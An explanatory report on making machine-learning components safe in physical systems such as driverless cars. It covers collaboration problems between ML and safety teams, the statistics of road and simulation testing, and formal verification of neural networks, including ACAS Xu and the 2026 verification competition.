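- The two communities have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them if machine learning is to fulfil its promise in physical systems.
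- Machine learning now matches or beats people at many tasks, but it brings classification errors and openness to attack into machines that can hurt someone.
- Learned components fall short of safety standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. Developers must redesign them to keep a verified accuracy throughout the conditions of use.
- Safe integration needs a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering.
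- Guidance has progressed, but governments and standards bodies still need new rules and testing methods.

Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers hardly talk to each other. The committee wrote that the researchers seem ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks, while the engineers are sceptical of learned models. Some of the engineers' standards forbid certain uses of these models.

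### Where the two groups disagree

Dietterich said at a webinar that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake could injure somebody (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

Suppose a carmaker must choose between two networks. Network A misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent at dusk, while network B misses 3 per cent at any time. If 5 per cent of encounters happen at dusk, A misses 1.95 per cent overall, fewer than B. If the share of dusk encounters rises to 25 per cent in winter, A misses 5.75 per cent, while B still misses 3 per cent.

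The National Academies propose test datasets that record how severe the harm could be in each scenario. If p(s) is the share of encounters that belong to scenario *s*, e(s) the network's error rate there and h(s) the severity of the harm, the task would be to keep the risk

Σ p(s) · e(s) · h(s)

below a tolerable level for a whole range of possible mixes of scenarios, including mixes that differ from the training data. A developer working to this target could no longer make up for errors at dusk with better results at noon.

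The two groups also evaluate different things. Machine-learning researchers mostly test the model by itself, which the committee calls learner-centric evaluation. Application-centric evaluation tests the complete system where people will use it, and the committee found very little established practice for it. For the braking car, a learner-centric test measures the share of pedestrians the network finds in a set of images, while an application-centric test shows whether the car stops. A network that finds slightly fewer people may be the safer choice if it first detects them at 40 metres instead of 30, because that gives a car travelling at 45 mph another half a second. The committee compares 97 per cent accuracy in image recognition with an error rate of one in a billion, but the first figure is a component's score and the second is a target for the whole system, so the rest of the system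 has to compensate for the component's errors.

Pappas described another disagreement about where a system should work. Safety engineers restrict the domain until they can meet the required performance, while machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises to every environment. An engineer might allow automated driving only on dry motorways in daylight. A researcher would rather collect more varied images and improve the model everywhere, but then the model's limits are only implicit in its data, and nobody can say exactly where it stops being dependable. This disagreement seems the easiest to settle, because a company can train a model on roads worldwide and still permit its use on only a few of them.

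### What goes wrong between teams

The committee relied on its members' expertise and on what specialists told it. Interviews with practitioners provide a separate check. For an early study, *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations about how data scientists and software engineers build products together. They found friction in deciding what the model must do, agreeing on the quality and quantity of training data, and fitting the finished model into the product. They did not select for safety-critical products, so the study is mainly evidence about collaboration.

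In one of their cases, a company wanted software for quality control in its own production process and had four data scientists at another company build the model. The product team set the requirements and supplied confidential data, and the data scientists delivered a ready-to-use model. The relationship was formal and distant. This division of work is sensible, but an outside team knows little about the factory beyond what its customer thinks to mention.

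In the car industry, the requirements themselves may be out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies and three research institutes between March and June 2025, mostly about the Swedish industry. They conclude that developers change models and sensors faster than anyone rewrites the requirements or repeats the tests. For example, a new camera may have a different range or field of view. If the people who combine camera and radar data are not told, they may not recalibrate their software, and the car may misjudge where a pedestrian is. Saeeda and Abraham attribute such lapses to divided ownership, late communication and unclear accountability, and they blame the difference in speed more than negligence.

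One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement for a new version was that "even if there is a regression, it is justified by an improvement somewhere else". A regression is a task at which the new version does worse. The principle is reasonable, since safety engineers make trade-offs too. But they would want to know which pedestrians the new version misses, how badly those people could be hurt, and who decided that the improvement justified missing them.

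The study gives stronger evidence that requirements change than that these changes cause harm. Many of the quoted remarks are general, such as the comment that software is becoming what sets cars apart, and much of the link to outdated requirements comes from Saeeda and Abraham rather than the people they quote.

Labelling adds another boundary, because specialist suppliers do much of it. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, interviewed 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, and listed 18 recurring kinds of error. Some are slips, such as a badly drawn box. Others come from poor communication, as when labellers do not know what the data are for or have no way to report a recurring problem. One interviewee recalled uncertainty over whether a pedestrian on a scooter counted as relevant.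 Such questions matter because the labels are part of the network's specification, though a labeller may think them minor. If two labellers guess differently, the network learns from both answers.

Practitioners who reviewed the list found it useful and compared it to a failure mode and effects analysis, so at least one habit of safety engineering seems to transfer easily. But the researchers cut the list from 64 candidate problems to 18 by removing every problem that interviewees had mentioned three times or fewer. This makes the list easier to use, but a safety engineer would want to check whether any of the rare problems were dangerous before dropping them.

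Safety engineers and machine-learning developers mean different things by "validation", which causes confusion. For a safety engineer, it means checking that the specification itself is right, including whether it accounts for wheelchair users. Machine-learning developers mean testing a model on data held back from training, and a network can pass that test even if none of the images show a wheelchair.

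Scores on held-back data can also be too high because of data leakage, in which the same or very similar data end up in both the training set and the test set. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) asked ten people at one carmaker about leakage: two system designers, six people who worked on data and models, and two verification engineers. One of the machine-learning engineers had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for validation.

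Randomly splitting video images into training and test sets is a mistake, because images taken a moment apart are almost identical. With a 70/30 split, 91 per cent of test images (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) have the image just before or after them in the training set, often showing the same pedestrian in nearly the same position. The network may score well only because it has memorised the street. The usual remedy is to put all the images from a given drive or place in the same set.

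All ten interviewees roughly understood leakage, but their jobs affected what they looked for. Those who built models thought about how to split the data, while designers and verification engineers thought about whether the data covered every scenario. A team can pass one check and fail the other. For example, it could separate its data perfectly by street but have no images of snow, or it could collect images of every kind of weather but let near-duplicates of training images into the test set.

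All six people who worked on data and models had encountered data leakage, some of them only in academic or personal projects. Those who had encountered it in industry said they caught it in a feasibility study or pilot, long before a product went on sale. Their accounts are reassuring but cover only the leaks they noticed. A common warning sign was a result that looked too good to be true, so a small leak might look like ordinary progress. The designers and verification engineers, who could have provided an independent check, said they had never encountered leakage.

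So the divide seems to matter, at least for the cost of development and the reliability of test scores. It is much less clear whether it leads to injuries, because neither Babu and colleagues nor Saeeda and Abraham connect these faults to a crash. Both studies are also about carmaking, and teams that build aircraft or run power grids may work differently.

### Culture or incentives?

Perhaps engineers and machine-learning researchers behave differently mainly because their employers reward different things. Researchers can publish improvements in average scores, and product teams get credit for shipping on time. Few people are promoted for preventing accidents.

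Some of the interview evidence supports this view, because it points to obstacles that would remain even if everyone had taken the same courses. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) showed FMEA and STPA to 30 practitioners at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviews suggested that the methods would give useful structure but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions, and only two of the 30 practitioners were engineers. They also cite a smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, in which eight interviews pointed to a lack of team incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate the work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* explains that hazard analysis is rare in software with learned components because it takes a lot of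 labour and depends on scarce experts.

Incentives also affect who learns from an accident. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) reports interviews with twelve insiders from twelve organisations about the barriers to sharing safety-critical driving data. Recordings of near misses are expensive to collect and valuable to competitors, so a company has a commercial reason to keep them private, whatever its engineers believe about openness.

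Incentives explain only part of the difference. Verification engineers have good reason to look for leakage because their job is to find faults, yet those whom Babu and colleagues interviewed thought mainly about coverage. A data architect at the same carmaker said that every colleague in machine learning was "painfully aware" of leakage. That sounds like a professional standard that safety engineers could learn from. Incentives probably determine whether a team does a safety analysis, while training and vocabulary affect what the analysis misses. If so, a new degree will not help much in a company that rewards only speed.

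Machine-learning researchers could also object that their habits produced the abilities engineers now want. The National Academies accept much of this. They credit ImageNet, on which researchers competed, with spurring deep learning, and they list a shortage of benchmarks for safety-critical tasks among their ten research gaps. Researchers who test the safety properties of neural networks now hold competitions too. Competition works well when the score measures the right thing, so there is a stronger case for changing the score than for ending the competitions. Trying to build networks that generalise also has a safety benefit, because a network that copes with unfamiliar clothing is less likely to miss a child in a dinosaur costume.

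Engineering's own record is a more uncomfortable objection. According to Rismani and colleagues, safety engineering took shape around the Second World War, after military operators realised that many losses came from avoidable design flaws. Its methods have greatly reduced accidents, but disasters still happen. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty readings from a single sensor. The software contained no learned component, the manufacturer belonged to the industry with perhaps the strongest safety culture, and the regulator had certified the aircraft. Congressional investigators listed production pressure among the causes. Engineers have better methods for preventing such accidents than machine-learning researchers, but the methods work only if the organisation lets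 people act on the results.

### Attempts to bring the fields together

In the National Academies' outline of the new discipline, a team would specify how much training data each scenario in the operational design domain needs and how that data must vary. Developers would set accuracy targets according to the possible harm. A separate verification team would write its own data requirements and collect its own data, so that the developers' mistakes would be less likely to recur in the tests. The committee also suggests having several teams write requirements independently and comparing them, since agreement would be a good sign. If one team remembered scooter riders and another did not, the comparison would expose the omission before anyone trained a network.

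This plan addresses several of the faults that interviewees described. For example, collecting data separately would guard against leakage. But it would be expensive, and it would not by itself ensure that people tell each other about a new camera.

The committee's precedent is the set of programmes through which the National Science Foundation, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and other US agencies brought computing and physical engineering together from around 2000. It credits them with a "profound impact" on health care, transport, farming and manufacturing, but gives no figures alongside that claim. Although its remit excluded recommendations, it then says the time has come for an equally bold effort on AI in the physical world. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a National Science Foundation programme, already supports this kind of work. However, research grants mostly produce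 papers, and the number of papers would not show whether companies build safer machines.

Some joint efforts involve a narrower range of disciplines than they seem to. SERC's *Archimedes Workshop 2024 Workshop Report* (2024) describes a meeting on trustworthy AI held by four research organisations from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. All four specialise in systems engineering or closely related work, though the guests included speakers from an AI institute. The participants received training in systems thinking and drew up a research plan. The German partner's paper contrasted engineers with social scientists rather than machine-learning researchers. Engineers tend to define trustworthiness as a collection of measurable technical properties, while social scientists also ask whether people see good intentions and integrity.

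Education is the most popular proposal. The National Academies want graduate courses that teach the design of learned components together with system safety, security and human-machine cooperation. Jonathan How, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who served on the committee, said in the webinar that companies should also retrain their current engineers. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* recommends that students learn data-driven methods, ethics and how to work with AI agents alongside the fundamentals.

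Nahar and colleagues explain why each group would have to learn from the other. Data-science courses typically give students a fixed dataset and end before anyone builds a product. Software engineers who take up data science without further training are often naive about building models. A short course on data leakage for verification engineers, and one on hazard analysis for model developers, would fill specific gaps at little cost.

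The interview studies record what people remember and recommend, so they cannot show whether mixed teams or joint courses reduce faults. Researchers could test this in an experiment by giving mixed and separate teams the same pedestrian detector with three planted faults: a leaked test set, inconsistent labels for scooter riders, and a requirement written for an old camera. They could then count how many faults each team found and measure how long it took.

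## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

Engineers and machine-learning researchers disagree about what to measure, but both accept test results as evidence. For the braking car, the most direct test is to drive it for a long time and count its failures. Testers don't need to know how the network works, which is a great advantage when nobody can fully specify or trace what it has learned. The drawback is that the test requires a lot of driving, and a short calculation gives the amount.

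### The rule of three

Suppose that a machine fails in any given hour with probability *p*, and that the hours are independent. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. A machine with a high failure rate is unlikely to get through a long test, so a clean record puts a limit on *p*. To find that limit, set the chance of a clean record to 5 per cent:

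e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After *n* failure-free hours, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The same rule works for miles, flights or encounters with pedestrians. If a car has detected all 300 pedestrians it has encountered, the upper bound on the rate at which it fails to detect them is 1 per cent, provided that the encounters were independent and resemble those it will have later.

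*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the "95 per cent" means a machine with a failure rate above the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the machine has a failure rate within the bound, because that probability also depends on what engineers knew before the test.

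For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years for one machine. A thousand machines running at once would still need 340 years. A target this strict can be justified. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft also has several systems that could cause a disaster.

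Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about ordinary software, as did two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Both pairs also considered whether testers could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In Butler and Finelli's example, removing bugs had reduced a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 bug fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take more than 300,000 years.

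Testing first finds the bugs that cause frequent failures, leaving those that rarely cause them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Software without machine learning has this problem too, but neural networks make it worse, mainly because engineers have less evidence other than test results to rely on.

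### How far would a car have to drive?

The best-known calculation for cars comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a maker would need them to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

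Those 275 million miles are a minimum, because they would be enough only if nobody died during the test. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, instead of only showing that it is below a limit. The same fleet would need about 400 years to drive that far.

The rates of more frequent events are much easier to test. The police-reported injury rate was 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches it. Road testing can therefore show fairly soon whether a car has many minor crashes, but the results are weak evidence about deaths unless minor and fatal crashes have similar causes.

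A larger fleet would also shorten the test, with 10,000 cars covering 275 million miles in less than seven weeks. But the maker would have to put 10,000 unproven cars on public roads, making other road users part of the experiment, and the strongest statistical evidence would arrive too late to inform that decision. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it could be impossible to gauge safety accurately until very many of the vehicles are in use.

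### Is 97 per cent accuracy far from one in a billion?

The National Academies compare 97 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with an error rate of one in a billion, but both sides of the comparison have problems.

The 97.0 per cent is a "top-5" score from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), which means the network makes five guesses for each image and gets full credit if any is right. When only its best guess counted, the same network scored 84.3 per cent. This stricter score is closer to what a car needs, because its planner can make little use of a list that ranks "pedestrian" fifth. Neither score is good evidence of how reliably a car would brake. ImageNet tests whether a network can name the main object in a photograph, often from among very similar categories such as breeds of dog, and confusing two breeds is unlikely to cause a crash.

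The units also differ, because ImageNet accuracy is a share of images and the aviation target of one in a billion is a rate per hour. At ten images a second, a network processes 36,000 images an hour, so a 3 per cent error rate would produce 1,080 errors an hour. Measured per hour, the gap is far wider than it appears from the National Academies' figures. But most of those errors would cause no accident, because they would involve somebody on the pavement or last for a single image. Errors in successive images are also correlated, so 1,080 errors might be 20 episodes of several seconds each.

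A valid conversion has to follow the chain from an error to an injury. For missed pedestrians, a simple version is

injuries per hour = r · m · s · h

where

- *r* is the number of encounters per hour in which the car must brake to avoid hitting someone
- *m* is the share of these in which the network detects the person too late
- *s* is the share of late detections that nothing else makes up for, such as a radar or the driver
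- *h* is the share of the resulting collisions that injure someone.

Accuracy per image does not determine *m*. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian only if the network misses five images in a row. With a 3 per cent error rate and independent errors, this would happen in about 2 encounters in 100 million. If the network instead detects each person in either all five images or none, it would happen in 3 encounters in 100. The same accuracy can therefore give values of *m* that differ by a factor of more than a million.

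The conversion makes testing more manageable. Engineers can estimate *r* from recordings of ordinary driving, and 300 independent encounters on a test track without a late detection would give a bound of 1 per cent on *m*. The hardest factor to estimate is *s*, because it concerns only the encounters in which the network has already failed. Low sun that hides a pedestrian from the camera may also dazzle the driver. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if one version of a program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Engineers who multiply the average failure rates of the network and the driver will therefore underestimate how often both fail.

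Needless braking requires a separate calculation and is hard to count. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. An analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation that may itself be wrong. They also treat each decision by the car's safety monitor, rather than each camera image, as one trial, and concede that even successive decisions are only roughly independent.

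### Starting from what engineers already know

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if engineers know nothing about the car before it goes on the road. Bayesian inference lets them include earlier evidence. They describe their beliefs about the failure rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the test results. But when a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and nobody can really justify a whole distribution.

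Zhao and colleagues use a cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor only has to defend a statement such as "we are 90 per cent confident that the rate is below ε". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least confidence in the final claim. If θ is the confidence at the start and the car drives *n* miles without failure, the confidence that its failure rate is no higher than *p* is at least

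θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose a maker wants to show with 95 per cent confidence that its car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and that its engineers were aiming for a car 100 times safer. The formula then gives these distances:

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
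| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can cut the required driving by three-quarters, but prior confidence of 50 per cent barely reduces it. In the last row, the engineers already had all the confidence they wanted before the road test, so the test adds nothing. The method makes this explicit, and shifts the argument to where the prior came from.

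Zhao and colleagues suggest getting evidence from simulation and from verifying simple safety subsystems that need not use machine learning, such as one that stops the car. Another possible source is the maker's record with earlier products, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this provides little evidence. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method, and all of its *n* previous products met their target, the probability that the next one will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so it takes eight successes to reach 90 per cent. Confirming that eight earlier cars were 100 times safer than human drivers would itself have required driving each of them for tens of billions of miles.

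A single failure can also greatly reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. If the assessor assumes only that the total failure rate has some minimum, one recorded failure of a known type reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. No amount of later success restores it, because the assessor has not ruled out that a good monitor would practically never fail in that way. An assessor whose log omits the type of failure would reach a more optimistic conclusion, that a finite number of further successes is enough to restore confidence. An assessor who knows the type can also recover confidence after a finite run of successes, but only with evidence that even a good monitor sometimes fails in each way. Carmakers should at least record which kind of failure occurred.

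Tests may also be related to each other, as when a car drives past the same school every morning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a test fails when the previous one failed.

### Testing the moments that matter

Most of the 275 million miles would be uneventful because emergency braking is needed only occasionally, so testers could skip the empty roads and test only the encounters. Butler and Finelli calculated how much time this can save for a system that must not fail more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. If the system receives ten inputs a second and testers work in real time, they would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 16 months.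 This approach doesn't help with aircraft flight controls, because they receive inputs all the time. The braking car falls somewhere in between, because it rarely needs to brake but could brake needlessly at any moment.

In scenario-based testing, engineers test each scenario in the operational design domain many times and add up the results:

P(failure) = Σ p(s) · e(s) + failures in scenarios nobody listed

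As before, p(s) is the share of encounters in scenario *s*, but e(s) is now the whole car's failure rate in that scenario. The sum is easy enough to estimate, but the last term is dangerous because, at worst, the car fails in every scenario missing from the list.

The Good-Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, roughly estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of encounters so far. If engineers record a million encounters and 50 types appear only once, about one future encounter in 20,000 will be of a type they have never seen. To get this down to one in 100 million, they would need at least 100 million recorded encounters, so sorting encounters into types would not much reduce the testing needed. Using broader types would lower the estimate, but "pedestrian crossing" would then cover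 both the people the network detects and the wheelchair user it misses.

Importance sampling deals with scenarios that are on the list but rare. Testers make dangerous situations far more common in simulation than on the road, then give each failure less weight to compensate. If P(x) is the probability of situation *x* on the road and Q(x) its probability in the simulator, the estimate from *n* simulated runs is

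P(failure) ≈ (1/n) · Σ 1(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where 1(x) equals 1 if the car fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose that a child runs out from behind a van in one encounter in a million. The testers include the child in one run in ten, so each failure gets a weight of one in 100,000. If they do 10,000 runs and the car hits the child 20 times, the estimated failure rate is 2 in 100 million encounters. With the natural mix of situations, they would have needed about 50 million runs to see one such collision.

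The calculation is sound, but it assumes that P(x) is accurate. If children run out ten times as often as the testers assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. The method also leaves out any situation that never occurs in the simulator.

Adaptive search is used to find failures rather than to estimate how often they occur. A program runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a collision, and changes the pedestrian's speed, the lighting or the parked van's position to make the next run more dangerous. This finds bugs efficiently, but 40 collisions in 1,000 runs does not mean a 4 per cent failure rate, because the program was looking for collisions. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety unless the testers know that the search works. They could check by planting a fault in the car's software and seeing whether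 the program finds it.

### From trained traffic to generated worlds

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) combined search with importance sampling in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, when it would be most revealing. Ordinary training worked badly because most traffic is uneventful, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. They then weighted the results to correct for the extra dangerous manoeuvres, so that the estimated crash rate still applied to normal traffic.

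They tried the method with a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, surrounding it with simulated vehicles, and reported that it speeds up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At the upper figure, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to 2,750. This was a major advance, though the result depends on how well the simulated drivers match real ones. Because the other vehicles existed only in software, the trials tested the car's decisions much more than its ability to detect its surroundings.

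Newer simulators also aim to test perception. In 2025 the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, a model that generates video for several car cameras at once and lets engineers choose the weather, the road layout and the movements of other road users. In February 2026 the driverless-taxi company Waymo introduced a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera and lidar data. Its examples included events that a test fleet might never record, such as a tornado. Engineers can now generate a specific scene, such as a wheelchair user at dusk in the rain, instead of waiting for a test car to encounter it.

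Generated worlds are very promising for finding failures but harder to use for estimating a failure rate. A model that can generate a tornado does not necessarily provide the probability of meeting one, so engineers still need another source for P(x). The generator also learned from recordings. If those contained few wheelchairs, the wheelchairs it generates may look wrong, and a detector trained on the same recordings could be weak in the same cases.

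### Does the simulator predict the road?

Companies already rely heavily on simulation. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion, according to Zhao and colleagues. The simulated miles count as evidence only if a car that fails on the road would also fail in the simulator.

Testers can check a simulator's accuracy by repeating simulated encounters on a track, but the rule of three applies again. If they repeat 300 encounters and every result matches the simulation, the simulator could still be wrong in 1 per cent of cases. On that evidence alone, a billion simulated runs without a failure would not support a claim much better than one failure in 100 real encounters.

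Engineers can trust a simulation more where they understand the physics. The equations for a braking car are well established, so a simulation of the planner and brakes deserves a good deal of confidence. Camera and radar data are harder to simulate. Rueß and Burton mention lens flare that distorts an image and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. In the night tests by Kidd and Spivey, two cars failed to slow down for a dummy wearing reflective strips. A simulator that drew the strips as ordinary clothing could have missed the problem. Checking whether a simulator reproduces failures already found on a track is therefore a better test than judging how realistic its images look, especially if its designers did not know about those failures.

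### Does a software update void the earlier miles?

All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but makers keep changing the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. Under that strict rule, updates limit what road testing can show. A fleet of 100 cars covers about 2.5 million miles in six weeks. If the maker updates the software every six weeks, testing can at best show that the death rate is below about 120 per 100 million miles, which is more than 100 times the human rate.

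There are good reasons for the rule when a change affects driving, though it seems too strict for a change to the radio. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the system for a long time again. Retraining a pedestrian detector changes its parameters, and the National Academies note that small changes to data or model parameters can have very large effects on a system's behaviour.

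An assessor can give the old miles partial weight instead of keeping or discarding them all. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in the same city in summer. The assessor states their confidence that summer is no more dangerous for the car than winter, and conservative Bayesian inference then gives the winter evidence some weight. In the example, this confidence is 90 per cent, partly because the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14 per cent in winter to 9 per cent in summer. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace about 120 summer ones.

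Substituting winter scenarios for summer ones at roughly eight to one is useful, but further winter driving adds less and less. With 200 summer scenarios, the first 1,000 winter ones raise the guaranteed confidence from 84 to 90 per cent, where it levels off. The limit comes from the assessor's starting beliefs, including the 90 per cent, which is a judgement because summer has less rain but may also have more children playing in the street.

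The example also changes only the surroundings, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues had already extended the conservative method to a new version of the car, again using the assessor's belief about how the old and new failure rates compare. That belief is difficult to defend for a retrained network. Engineers can replay old recordings to check whether the new network misses anyone the old one found. This takes little effort and catches many regressions, but recordings cannot show everything that would happen next. If the new car brakes earlier, its camera would see a different scene from the one in the recording.

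A maker could also keep a simple safety subsystem unchanged, which takes over when the learned software goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this might keep the whole car's failure rate roughly constant while the network changes, so miles driven with the subsystem before an update would still be some evidence of reliability afterwards. They call this only a first approximation, because each new network makes different mistakes and the subsystem may be worse at catching them.

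## What can be proved about a neural network that controls a machine?

Road testing covers only the situations that the test cars encounter, and every software update makes the earlier miles weaker evidence. Formal verification can prove that a network behaves as required for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no tester would think of, and a computer can often repeat the proof on a new version of the network within minutes. However, someone must first define the inputs and the required behaviour mathematically, which is much easier for some machines than for others.

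### How a verifier works

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It either proves that the property holds for every input in the set, finds an input for which it fails (a counterexample), or runs out of time. Many verifiers begin by searching for a counterexample, since one is enough to disprove the property. If they find none, they try to prove that none exists.

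No program can try every input separately, so the verifier passes the whole set through the network at once. For each unit in each layer, it calculates a lowest and a highest possible value. A network with one input and two units is enough to show the method:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x from 0 to 2

ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Suppose y is a braking command, and the property to prove is that y always stays between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking).

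The simplest method uses plain intervals. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so y must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is correct but too wide, because the intervals do not record that both units receive the same x. To reach −1, x would have to be 0 in the first unit and 2 in the second. The verifier therefore cannot rule out a bad command, even though it has not found one.

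The verifier can do better by splitting the inputs at x = 1, where the second unit switches on, and keeping the formulas instead of only the intervals:

- From 0 to 1, the second unit gives 0, so y = x, which runs from 0 to 1.
- From 1 to 2, both units are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

Together, the two cases give the true range, 0 to 1, and prove the property. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because plain intervals on the upper half still give 0 to 2.

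Each split can double the number of cases, so good verifiers first tighten the bounds in other ways. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading tool, α,β-CROWN, that encloses the network's curves between straight lines and adjusts the lines to get the best bounds. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is never above the line x/2 and never below the line x − 1. Therefore y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is at least 0, and at most x − (x − 1) = 1, so the lines give the exact range without any splitting. In a large network even the best lines leave gaps, so the tool splits some units, recalculates the bounds, and repeats this until it has settled every case or run out of time.

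### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance between the two aircraft and their speeds. Its five outputs are scores for different pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Engineers can state useful properties in terms of these inputs and outputs, such as that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is nearby, straight ahead and approaching.

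In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University checked such properties with a tool called Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's input and output to violate the ReLU function, then repairs them, and splits the unit into two cases only if the repairs keep failing. This avoids most of the splits, which let Katz and colleagues verify networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

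Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days and others never finished. At the 2026 verification competition, three tools each settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47. The failures are as useful to an engineer as the proofs because each comes with a specific encounter in which the network's scores are wrong.

### What the 2026 competition settled

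Thirteen tools took part in the competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. These are its results on six of the sets:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Planning power flows in a grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 10 minutes | 62 | 6 | 1 |
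| Sorting small photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Marking objects in small images (YOLO) | not clearly stated | 5 minutes | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Naming the object in a large photograph (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property for the largest network in the table, but none for the much smaller traffic-sign networks. The set of inputs that a proof must cover matters more. Some of the problems for the largest network allow only a single pixel to change, while those for the traffic-sign networks allow every pixel to change.

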